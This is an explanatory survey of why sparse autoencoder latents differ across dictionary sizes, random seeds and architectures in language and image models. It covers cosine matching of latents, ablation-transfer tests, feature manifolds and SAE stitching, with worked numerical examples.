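# Instability of sparse autoencoder latents across dictionary sizes, random seeds and architectures

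## What are the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and what would make them canonical?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to break down the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and many latents respond to something a person can name. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists latents for Albert Einstein, rugby and the Android operating system.

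Changing the number of latents, the random starting weights or the design of an SAE changes part of its dictionary. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would converge on the network's own units, but so far this has not happened. In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues still named variation between training runs as a limit on how far anyone can rely on SAE results.

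### From activation vectors to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token with a list of numbers called an activation vector. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and thousands in larger models, and it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. SAEs mostly work on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

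Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. The directions need not line up with the neurons or be exactly perpendicular to one another, so a space of 768 dimensions can hold far more than 768 of them, provided that only a few are in use at once. If activations have this form, an SAE is a tool for recovering the directions.

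It has two parts. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the activation of each latent i from that latent's encoder weights eᵢ and a bias cᵢ:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then multiplies each activation by the latent's decoder direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

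Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small over a great many activation vectors, without any labels for concepts:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number of active latents or the strength of their activations, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

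A small example with two-number activation vectors and three latents illustrates the trade-off between the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, S is the sum of the activations, and λ is 0.4. The input is x = (3, 4), and the encoder's weighted sums are −1, −0.5 and 4.8. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, the activations are 0, 0 and 4.8, so only latent 3 is active. The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). Its squared error is 0.04, the penalty is 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92, and the loss is 1.96.

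Latents 1 and 2 could reconstruct the same input exactly, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would then be 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The loss is therefore lower with one latent than with two, even though the reconstruction is slightly wrong. This doesn't show whether the network itself represents (3, 4) as one thing or as a combination of two, and most of the problems with SAEs come from this ambiguity.

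### Size, seed and architecture

Studies that compare dictionaries often vary their size, seed or architecture. The dictionary size is the number of latents. Leask and colleagues used SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on GPT-2 Small, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights and, in some studies, the order of the training data. Training adjusts the weights step by step, so different starting weights can lead to different final weights. The architecture is the form of the SAE, especially how it enforces sparsity.

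- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the design of the toy case. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and the L1 penalty is the sum of the activations. The penalty falls on the size of activations as well as on their number, so it shrinks them: in the example latent 3 would need an activation of 5 for a perfect reconstruction, but 4.8 gives the lower loss.
- **TopK**, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models at scale, keeps the k largest activations for each input and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as the most popular choice at present.
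- **BatchTopK** applies the same limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that k is only an average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw it use a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. Sums below the threshold become zero and sums above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents and ignores how active they are.

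### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one such set. Complete means that the set includes every feature the network uses, and atomic means that none of its units can be divided into smaller ones. The researchers are unsure whether any network has a canonical set.

Changing only the random seed is the cleanest test of uniqueness, because the data, dictionary size and architecture stay the same. If two runs give different latents, at most one of them can have found the canonical set. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a precondition for any claim to have found the true features. Agreement is not sufficient, because two runs can find the same wrong decomposition. Disagreement does not prove that no canonical set exists either, since training may have failed to find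 it. Changing the architecture is a weaker test of uniqueness, because different architectures minimise different losses and so might be expected to learn different latents.

Dictionary size affects the other two properties, completeness and atomicity. If a larger dictionary has a latent for something a smaller one cannot express, the smaller one is incomplete. But a larger dictionary can also contain latents that only combine what the smaller one already had. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover these with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours these nine latents, even though none of them is atomic.

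Both faults can have the same cause. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, considers a network with two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. An SAE with three latents may do best by giving one to each common feature and the last to the pair, leaving none for the rare feature. Adding latents may not fix this, because the two common features can combine in many proportions and each proportion can take up its own latent. In the extreme, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having latent directions that densely cover the whole space. We would learn nothing about the network from such a dictionary, so a low loss doesn't show that latents are real units.

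### Which differences count

Two dictionaries can look different and still be equivalent. The order of the latents doesn't matter because the reconstruction is a sum, so latent 12 in one SAE may be latent 4,017 in another, with the same weights. Rescaling a latent can also leave the reconstruction unchanged. For a ReLU latent, this happens if you halve the encoder weights and bias and double the length of the decoder direction. Researchers usually remove this freedom by fixing the length of the decoder directions at 1. Nelson and colleagues also ignore the sign of a direction, which is reasonable for SAEs that allow negative activations.

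If two SAEs have different sets of latents, a result found with one may not be reproducible with the other. Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on rugby, uses it to explain part of the model's behaviour, and switches it off to steer the output. If a second SAE has the same latent under another number, a colleague can find it and repeat the work. If the second SAE instead has one latent for ball games and another for Irish sport, the colleague will not find a rugby latent. The explanation then depends on which SAE the researcher happened to train, even if both reconstruct the activations equally well. Telling these cases apart requires a rule for matching latents across SAEs, usually one based on the angle between decoder directions.

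### Feature manifolds, tiles and cut points

So far every concept has had one direction, but some concepts have a range of values, with some values closer together than others. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents by the similarity of their decoder directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. A circle needs at least two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it.

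A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activation vectors along which a concept varies continuously. Each latent can only scale a single direction, so an SAE needs several latents to follow a curve. Often each latent is active on one stretch of the manifold, called its tile, and a cut point is where one tile ends and the next begins. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and each latent was active on its own arc. Finer tiling lowered the loss slightly. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs no longer tiled the manifold.

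Two dictionaries might each use three latents to represent the days of the week. In dictionary A, one latent is active on Monday and Tuesday, one on Wednesday and Thursday, and one from Friday to Sunday. Dictionary B, trained from another seed, has every cut point moved by a day, with one latent for Tuesday and Wednesday, one for Thursday and Friday, and one from Saturday to Monday. Both cover the whole week, and if the days are equally common and evenly spaced, both reconstruct them equally well. Yet no latent in A has an exact counterpart in B. On a perfect circle, the cut points could move by any angle without changing the loss.

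The week is a convenient example of this, but probably not a real continuum. Engels and colleagues found that the days formed seven clusters with nothing in between, although phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the point towards the neighbouring day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested those movements in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the point by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, the gaps between the days are natural places to divide the circle, and a dictionary with one latent per day would not be arbitrary. They did not test concepts such as colour,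 which vary continuously in the world.

A better candidate for a true continuum is the way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the model represents this number along a curve, and that ten latents of a close relative of the SAE tile the curve, each covering a range of counts. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, so the tiles overlap and one latent gives way to the next gradually. The tiles also looked much the same in dictionaries of different sizes, possibly because the start of the line anchors them. A continuous manifold can be cut in arbitrary places, but the data or the geometry may still determine where the cuts fall.

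Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that manifolds can explain much of the apparent instability of SAEs, since different starting weights may lead SAEs to tile the same manifold in different but equally valid ways. The older interpretation is that an SAE that lacks a latent that another SAE has missed a feature, in which case larger dictionaries and better training should help. But if SAEs divide a continuous structure at arbitrary places, no amount of training will reveal the correct divisions, and it makes more sense to study the manifold together with the whole group of latents that covers it. Both explanations can hold for different latents in the same dictionary, so the question is how many latents each one explains.

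## How is a latent in one dictionary matched to a latent in another?

Most studies match latents by comparing their decoder directions. They pair each latent with a similar one in the other dictionary and count the pair as a match if the similarity is above a threshold. But latents with similar directions can still be active on different inputs, and removing them can then affect the network differently.

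### Comparing decoder directions

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so differences in scale don't affect it.

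Several studies treat two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. A match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance, because almost any two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the cosine of two random directions is usually within 0.07 of zero, and even the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical, since the component of one along the other has only 0.7² = 49% of its squared length.

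Chance matters more for scores averaged over a whole dictionary, because many of the latents may have no real counterpart. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every score with that of a random dictionary. When compute was limited, the similarity between decoder directions could stay within 1.5% of this baseline even when reconstruction seemed to have converged.

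Latents can also match because their SAEs started from the same random seed. Balagansky and colleagues aligned SAE latents from adjacent layers of Gemma 2, a family of Google models, with good results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) report later learning from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection used for that work had started from the same seed, and they think the good results probably depend on this.

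### Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching

Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches each latent in A to the most similar latent in B. A1 and A2 both match B1, with cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.80, and A3 matches B3, at 0.90. All three latents count as shared because their similarities are above 0.7, and the mean similarity is 0.88. When the matching starts from B, only B1 and B3 count as shared, because the nearest neighbour of B2 is A1, at 0.40.

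One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total cosine. Here the best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15. Only two latents are now shared, and the mean cosine is 0.72. A2 no longer counts as shared because B1, which is fairly close to it, is already matched to A1.

Choosing the pairing with the highest total can also separate a latent from a very good partner. If the cosine between A2 and B1 were 0.86 instead of 0.80, the best pairing would match A2 with B1 and A1 with B2, for a total of 2.16. A1 would then be matched at a cosine of 0.40, even though its cosine with B1 is 0.95.

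Researchers find the best pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that avoids trying every possibility. Two dictionaries with only twenty latents each can be paired in more than two quintillion ways. The algorithm's computing time still grows with the cube of the number of latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching two SAEs with 65,536 latents each took a few hours.

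One-to-one matching makes most sense for dictionaries of the same size. If one SAE has 768 latents and the other 98,304, at least 97,536 latents of the larger one will go unmatched, whatever their directions are. Nearest-neighbour matching is more informative in that case, because it can show that many latents of the larger SAE lie close to the same latent of the smaller one.

For real SAEs of equal size, the choice of matching method hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose compared TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on part of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Most latents had the same cosine under both methods, and the proportion counted as shared was almost unchanged. The exceptions were latents like A2, whose nearest neighbour was already matched to another latent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) made the same check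 on GPT-2 and found that 97.8% of the latents matched by at least one method were matched by both.

### The 0.7 rule

Paulo and Belrose compute separate matchings from the decoder directions and the encoder weights. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In the example, A3 has a decoder cosine of 0.90 with B3, but it would not be shared if the encoder matching paired it with B2. In the first version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) called latents without such a partner "orphans".

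The rule works reasonably well because the cosines form two groups, one high and one low. The average cosine was 0.72 when the two matchings agreed on a latent's partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. But an average so close to the 0.7 threshold suggests that a fair number of latents with an agreed partner fall below it. The threshold is a convention and has no special basis in SAE theory.

Latents with similar directions also tend to have similar meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe latents from the texts on which they were active. In one pair with a cosine of 0.75, both latents responded to percent signs. In another pair, with a cosine of 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. These pairs were hand-picked, but Song and colleagues found the same pattern more systematically. They had a language model rate the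 similarity of matched latents' descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 1.7 for cosines below 0.11 to 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and to 8.3 for cosines above 0.58. These ratings support cosine as a measure, but they don't show that 0.7 is the right threshold, because the top group includes all cosines from 0.58 to 1.

Any matching threshold turns a gradual difference into a yes or no, so when latents tile a manifold, a slight shift in one latent's position can decide whether it counts as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several architectures. With a stricter threshold, fewer latents were matched in nearly every run and more were matched in almost none, but the ranking of the architectures stayed the same. Comparisons that use the same matching rule are therefore more reliable than any single percentage of shared latents.

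### Scores for dictionaries and for single latents

Song and colleagues avoid the threshold by averaging the cosines. Their Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) compares two dictionaries A and A′ with n latents each:

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/n) max over M of Σ |aᵢ · a′ⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′ⱼ‖)

The sum runs over the pairs (i, j) of a one-to-one matching M, and the maximum is over all such matchings. Taking the absolute value of the dot product makes opposite directions count as equal. The score for the three latents above is 0.72. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same except for the order, scale and sign of their latents.

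To test whether agreement between seeds indicates correctness, Song and colleagues built artificial data from 16 known directions, with three active at a time. They compared the agreement between five seeds with how well each SAE recovered the known directions. The two scores followed the same course during training and ended close together. In another test, with 160 latents for 80 known directions, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. The researchers argue that several latents can match one true direction about equally well, so different runs settle on different ones. The scoring probably adds to the gap, since the recovery score counts only the best 80 latents, while the agreement score (PW-MCC) counts all 160.

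PW-MCC is an average, so it also doesn't show how the cosines are distributed. Three pairs with cosines of 0.72 have about the same PW-MCC as three pairs with cosines of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, but all three latents pass the 0.7 threshold in the first case and only two in the second. Song and colleagues warn that the score can be high even when many rarely active latents are unstable, and they break the score down by how often latents are active.

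Gerasimov and colleagues score each latent separately. They train one SAE as the reference and N others from different seeds, and estimate the reappearance probability of latent i as

pᵢ = (number of the N other SAEs that contain a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to latent i) / N

In their main experiment, N was 95. They call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 95% (a counterpart in 91 or more of the other SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 5% (a counterpart in four or fewer).

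This measure can distinguish cases that look the same when only two SAEs are compared. If half of the latents in one SAE have a counterpart in the other, half of the latents might appear in every SAE, or each latent might appear in half of the SAEs. The figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose because Gerasimov and colleagues match latents by nearest neighbour and ignore the encoder.

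### Same direction, different activations

Two latents can have the same direction but activate on different inputs or with different strengths. For example, one might activate only on reports of rugby matches and the other on any mention of rugby. Switching off the first would change far fewer outputs than switching off the second.

Some methods compare activations instead of decoder directions. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the inputs that activate it most, weighted by activation strength. They compare two latents by measuring the distance between the network's activation vectors for their two sets of inputs. They designed this method to match latents across layers, where decoder directions are harder to compare, not across seeds.

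The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* describes a more extreme case with two separately trained networks. Most decoder directions had close matches, with a mean cosine of about 0.9, but the encoders failed badly when transferred between the networks. This is a harder test than comparing two SAEs on the same network, but it shows that a high decoder cosine can be poor evidence that the encoders match.

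### Removing a latent and its match

Even agreement in activation is only indirect evidence that removing either of two matched latents has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured the effect of removal directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Both models divide an image into patches and represent each patch with an activation vector at every layer. For each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with different seeds. Li then took 128 latents from each SAE and paired each latent with its one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per combination.

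For each pair, Li first removed the latent from one SAE by subtracting its activation times its decoder direction from every activation vector in the layer. The later layers then ran as usual, and Li recorded the change in the model's output, δ. Doing the same with the match from the other SAE gave a second change, δ′. The output error compares the two:

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

The sums run over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the first. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the strength just passes. Removing a latent that does nothing would give an error of 1, and an effect of the right size in a perpendicular direction would give 2.

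| Setting | Latents per SAE | Latents active at once | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 |

Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7. But of the pairs with cosines above 0.7, 41% failed in the first setting, 21% in the second and 11% in the third. In these models, the threshold was therefore more reliable for ruling pairs out than for ruling them in. Most of the failures were not close, since loosening the bound from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the shares that pass only to 16%, 46% and 75%.

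The passes are not due to chance. When Li matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random throughout training, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Li also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. Finally, Li swapped the encoders between latents but kept every decoder direction. These pairs all had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, and none passed.

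The differences between the settings are harder to interpret. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 552 of the 6,144 latents were active at once, which is not very sparse, so the low share there may be due to the SAEs as much as to the layer. All the SAEs were also trained on only 4,000 images. SAEs for language models usually train on far more data, so their shares could be quite different.

A failed match might only mean that the second SAE has split the latent into several. Li tested this with two kinds of replacement. The first added up to eight latents from the second SAE, one at a time, choosing whichever brought the sum closest to the original latent's contribution. The second used a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. Of the 3,814 pairs across the three settings that had at least one cosine of 0.7 or less, the first method produced a passing replacement for five and the second for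 17. For most of these pairs, the first method added no latents because none reduced the error.

This counts against simple splitting, in which the pieces add up to the original latent, but not against the possibility that the two SAEs divide the same range at different points. For example, one SAE might have a latent for Monday and Tuesday, while the other has one for Saturday to Monday and another for Tuesday and Wednesday. Any sum of the second SAE's latents that covers Monday also adds something on Saturday and Sunday, so replacing the first latent with such a sum would fail even though both SAEs cover the whole week.

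Li also wanted to know whether latents that pass the test keep their meaning in the other SAE. Li planned to name each latent after the labelled object on which it was mostly active, but more than 90% of latents had no such object.

### Why close directions can fail

Running the later layers for every latent is slow, so Li looked for a way to predict the result from the layer where the SAE is. Say that on some input the first latent has activation f and the second f′, and that c is the cosine between their decoder directions, which both have length 1. The squared distance between what the two latents add to the activation vector is f² + f′² − 2ff′c. Adding this up over all inputs and dividing by the sum of f² gives the layer error:

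layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here r is the overall size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, √(Σf′² / Σf²), and ρ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations. The cosine is 1 if the latents are active on the same inputs in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active together.

A pair with c = 0.95, ρ = 0.75 and r = 1 has directions only 18 degrees apart, but its layer error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.575, more than twice the bound of 0.25. If the activations were identical, the error would be 0.10, well within the bound.

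A threshold of 0.7 is lenient by this formula. For given values of c and ρ, the error is smallest when r equals cρ, where it is 1 − (cρ)². For the error to be 0.25 or lower, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore have a layer error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. In a separate DINOv2 setting, Li found that the cosine thresholds that best predicted which pairs would pass were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

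Together, these two thresholds gave the wrong prediction for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Predicting from a layer error of at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34. Li added this test after seeing the first results, but it was also more accurate on new images and on a second sample of latents. At layer 6 of DINOv2, computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers.

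In these models, latents that agree in both direction and activation nearly always agree in effect. In one clear exception, a pair had a layer error of only 0.178 on a fresh set of images but an output error of 0.451, because the later layers magnified a small difference. Li recommends screening pairs with the layer error and running the full test only when the final effect of an edit matters.

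## What does a larger dictionary add, and what does it redraw?

Some of the extra latents in a larger SAE may respond to things that a smaller SAE misses, while others respond to things the smaller SAE already captures but divide them more finely or differently. Leask and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by moving latents from one trained SAE into another, a method they call SAE stitching.

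They trained eight ReLU SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes doubling from 768 latents to 98,304. They trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty. The mean squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 in the smallest SAE to 1.14 in the largest, with 35 to 44 latents active per token. The first doubling lowered the error by 18% and the last by 6%. As a check on a second model, they compared two SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

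### Inserting one latent

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum, so a latent from another SAE simply adds one more term. With latents i from the smaller SAE and latents j from the larger one, the stitched reconstruction is

x̂ = αb + (1 − α)b′ + Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ f′ⱼd′ⱼ

Here b and b′ are the constant vectors of the two SAEs, and α is the share of latents that come from the smaller SAE. The choice of α hardly matters because the constant vectors are almost identical. Each latent keeps its own encoder weights, and a ReLU latent's activation doesn't depend on the other latents, so moving it doesn't change which inputs it is active on.

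If inserting the latent into the smaller SAE lowers the reconstruction error, the latent adds something that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably represented the same thing already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For example, the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents both have a latent for the word "with", and the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A reconstruction that used both latents would contain about twice as much of this direction as it should.

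Leask and colleagues inserted each of the 1,536 latents into the 768-latent SAE, one at a time. The effect depended strongly on the latent's maximum cosine, which is its cosine with the nearest decoder direction in the smaller SAE. They call a latent novel if its maximum cosine is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent if it is higher. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same work, give the counts:

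| | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents (879) | 281 | 598 |

By this rule, 43% of the latents in the larger SAE are novel. Differences between training runs can explain only a small part of this, since 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7 when both SAEs were the same size. The rule correctly predicts the direction of the change for 1,226 of the 1,536 latents (80%). Most of its mistakes are on reconstruction latents, nearly a third of which lowered the error. A latent can therefore have a close counterpart in the smaller SAE and still contribute something new.

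One novel latent activates on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE activate on words like "suggest" and "report" (cosine 0.35), "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and "protect" and "security" (0.30). On inputs where the "make sure" latent is inactive, the smaller SAE's error is 2.70 and the larger one's is 2.23, a gap of 0.48. On inputs where it is active, both errors are higher, at 3.29 and 2.52, and the gap widens to 0.77. The average over all 657 novel latents shows a similar pattern.

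Inserting all 657 novel latents lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, which is about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. The rest of the improvement must come from replacing latents that the smaller SAE already has.

### Swapping groups of latents

To decide which latents replace which, Leask and colleagues link a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger SAE if their cosine similarity is above the threshold. Latents linked directly or through other latents form a group. The researchers swap a group by removing all its latents from the smaller SAE and inserting all its latents from the larger one.

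With these two operations, they could move gradually from one SAE to the next. They first added the novel latents to the 768-latent SAE, which lowered the error and raised the number of active latents. Then they swapped the groups, which reduced the number of active latents because the larger SAE represents similar information more sparsely. Repeating this took them from 768 to 12,288 latents in four stages. The method also worked for the two Gemma Scope SAEs, with a threshold of 0.4.

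Leask and colleagues report that adding novel latents and swapping latents both improve reconstruction on average. Yet their appendix shows that most swaps raise the error, while almost all of them reduce the number of active latents. The average can still improve if a few large improvements outweigh many small losses. The swaps seem mainly to lower the sparsity penalty, whereas the novel latents improve reconstruction.

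Bussmann and Leask also tried building a dictionary from additions alone. They started with the 768-latent SAE and went through the larger ones in order of size, keeping only latents whose cosine similarity with every latent already kept was below 0.7. They kept about 40,000 of the 97,536 latents in the seven smallest SAEs. After they trained the decoder further, the combined dictionary reconstructed activations better than the SAE with 98,304 latents.

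This comparison is not quite fair, because the combined dictionaries use many more latents at once. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. An ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a lower error. Without further training, performance got worse as Bussmann and Leask added latents from more sizes. The "novel" latents, those below the 0.7 threshold, are not entirely new and still share part of their directions, so a sum of many of them overshoots.

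### Groups with several latents on both sides

Researchers had already noticed feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a large SAE replace a broad one in a small SAE. In one early example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In the graph, a clean split appears as a broad latent linked to several narrow ones, each of which is linked only to that broad latent.

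In some other groups in GPT-2, latents in the larger SAE link to several latents in the smaller one, and some of those smaller-SAE latents also link to further latents in the larger SAE. A larger-SAE latent linked to several smaller-SAE latents can't just be a narrower version of one of them.

Leask and colleagues suggest that such latents combine simpler ones, as a latent for blue squares would combine "blue" and "square". They support this with meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions down into parts. This is geometrically possible, but only just, because an equal mix of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, slightly above the threshold.

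A latent could also have two parents because the larger dictionary divides a manifold at different points. If two neighbouring latents tile a manifold, a new latent can cover the end of one tile and the beginning of the next. It then neither narrows an old concept nor combines two. The graph can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it records only which directions are close. It can even group latents that have little in common, since two perpendicular latents can both have a cosine above 0.7 with a third.

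### Three tiles redrawn as four

A moved cut point can also go unnoticed. Suppose that activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. A small SAE divides the circle into three equal tiles and a larger one into four, both starting at 0 degrees. Each decoder direction points to the middle of its tile, and each latent is active only on its own tile, at the strength that gives the best reconstruction. The cosines between the decoder directions are:

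| | Old tile 0–120° | Old tile 120–240° | Old tile 240–360° |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tile 0–90° | 0.97 | −0.71 | −0.26 |
| New tile 90–180° | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.97 |
| New tile 180–270° | −0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| New tile 270–360° | −0.26 | −0.71 | 0.97 |

At a threshold of 0.7, all four new latents count as reconstruction latents, and each has a link to exactly one old latent. Only one of the three old cut points remains, the one at 0, and nothing about the circle itself changes at any of these angles. The new tile from 90 to 180 degrees contains the old cut point at 120, so a third of it used to belong to the tile from 0 to 120 degrees. The links don't show this overlap, and they make it look as if the middle tile has split in two while the other two have become slightly narrower.

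If the larger SAE had six equal tiles instead, it would truly split the old ones, because every new tile would lie inside an old tile. You could then replace one old latent at a time with the two new latents inside its tile, and each swap would lower the error. But with four tiles, if you replace the latent for 0 to 120 degrees with the one for 0 to 90, no latent is active between 90 and 120. The average squared error rises from 0.29 to 0.32, although using all four new latents would lower it to 0.18. Moved cut points could therefore partly explain why most swaps in GPT-2 raised the error, but other mismatches between the SAEs would have the same effect.

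Comparing activations as well as directions would reveal the straddling tile. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) give each latent a mass proportional to its mean squared activation, scaled so that each dictionary's total is 1. They then look for the way to move one dictionary's mass onto the other that minimizes the average dissimilarity, weighted by the mass moved, between the activations of the paired latents.

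In a clean split, each new latent receives all its mass from one old latent. On the circle, the latent for 90 to 180 degrees would receive a third of its mass from the old latent for 0 to 120 and two thirds from the one for 120 to 240. This leaves out a smoothing term that Suvorikova and colleagues add to the cost. They tested the method on SAEs of equal size, where the correspondence could also be lopsided. In one pair, both latents responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". One sent 99% of its mass to the other, but this was only 55% of the mass that the other received.

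To tell whether a latent with two parents is a combination or a redrawn tile, one would have to check when the parents are active, as well as the shares of mass. "Blue" and "square" are both active on a blue square, whereas the two old tiles are active on different parts of the new one. This test is imperfect because real tiles can overlap near a cut point.

### How the threshold changes the result

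The circle also shows how sensitive the categories are to the threshold, even when the tiles stay the same. If the threshold were 0.71 instead of 0.7, the latents for 90 to 180 and 180 to 270 degrees would count as novel, although the old tiles already covered the whole circle. At 0.25, each of these two latents would link to two old latents, and all seven latents would form a single group.

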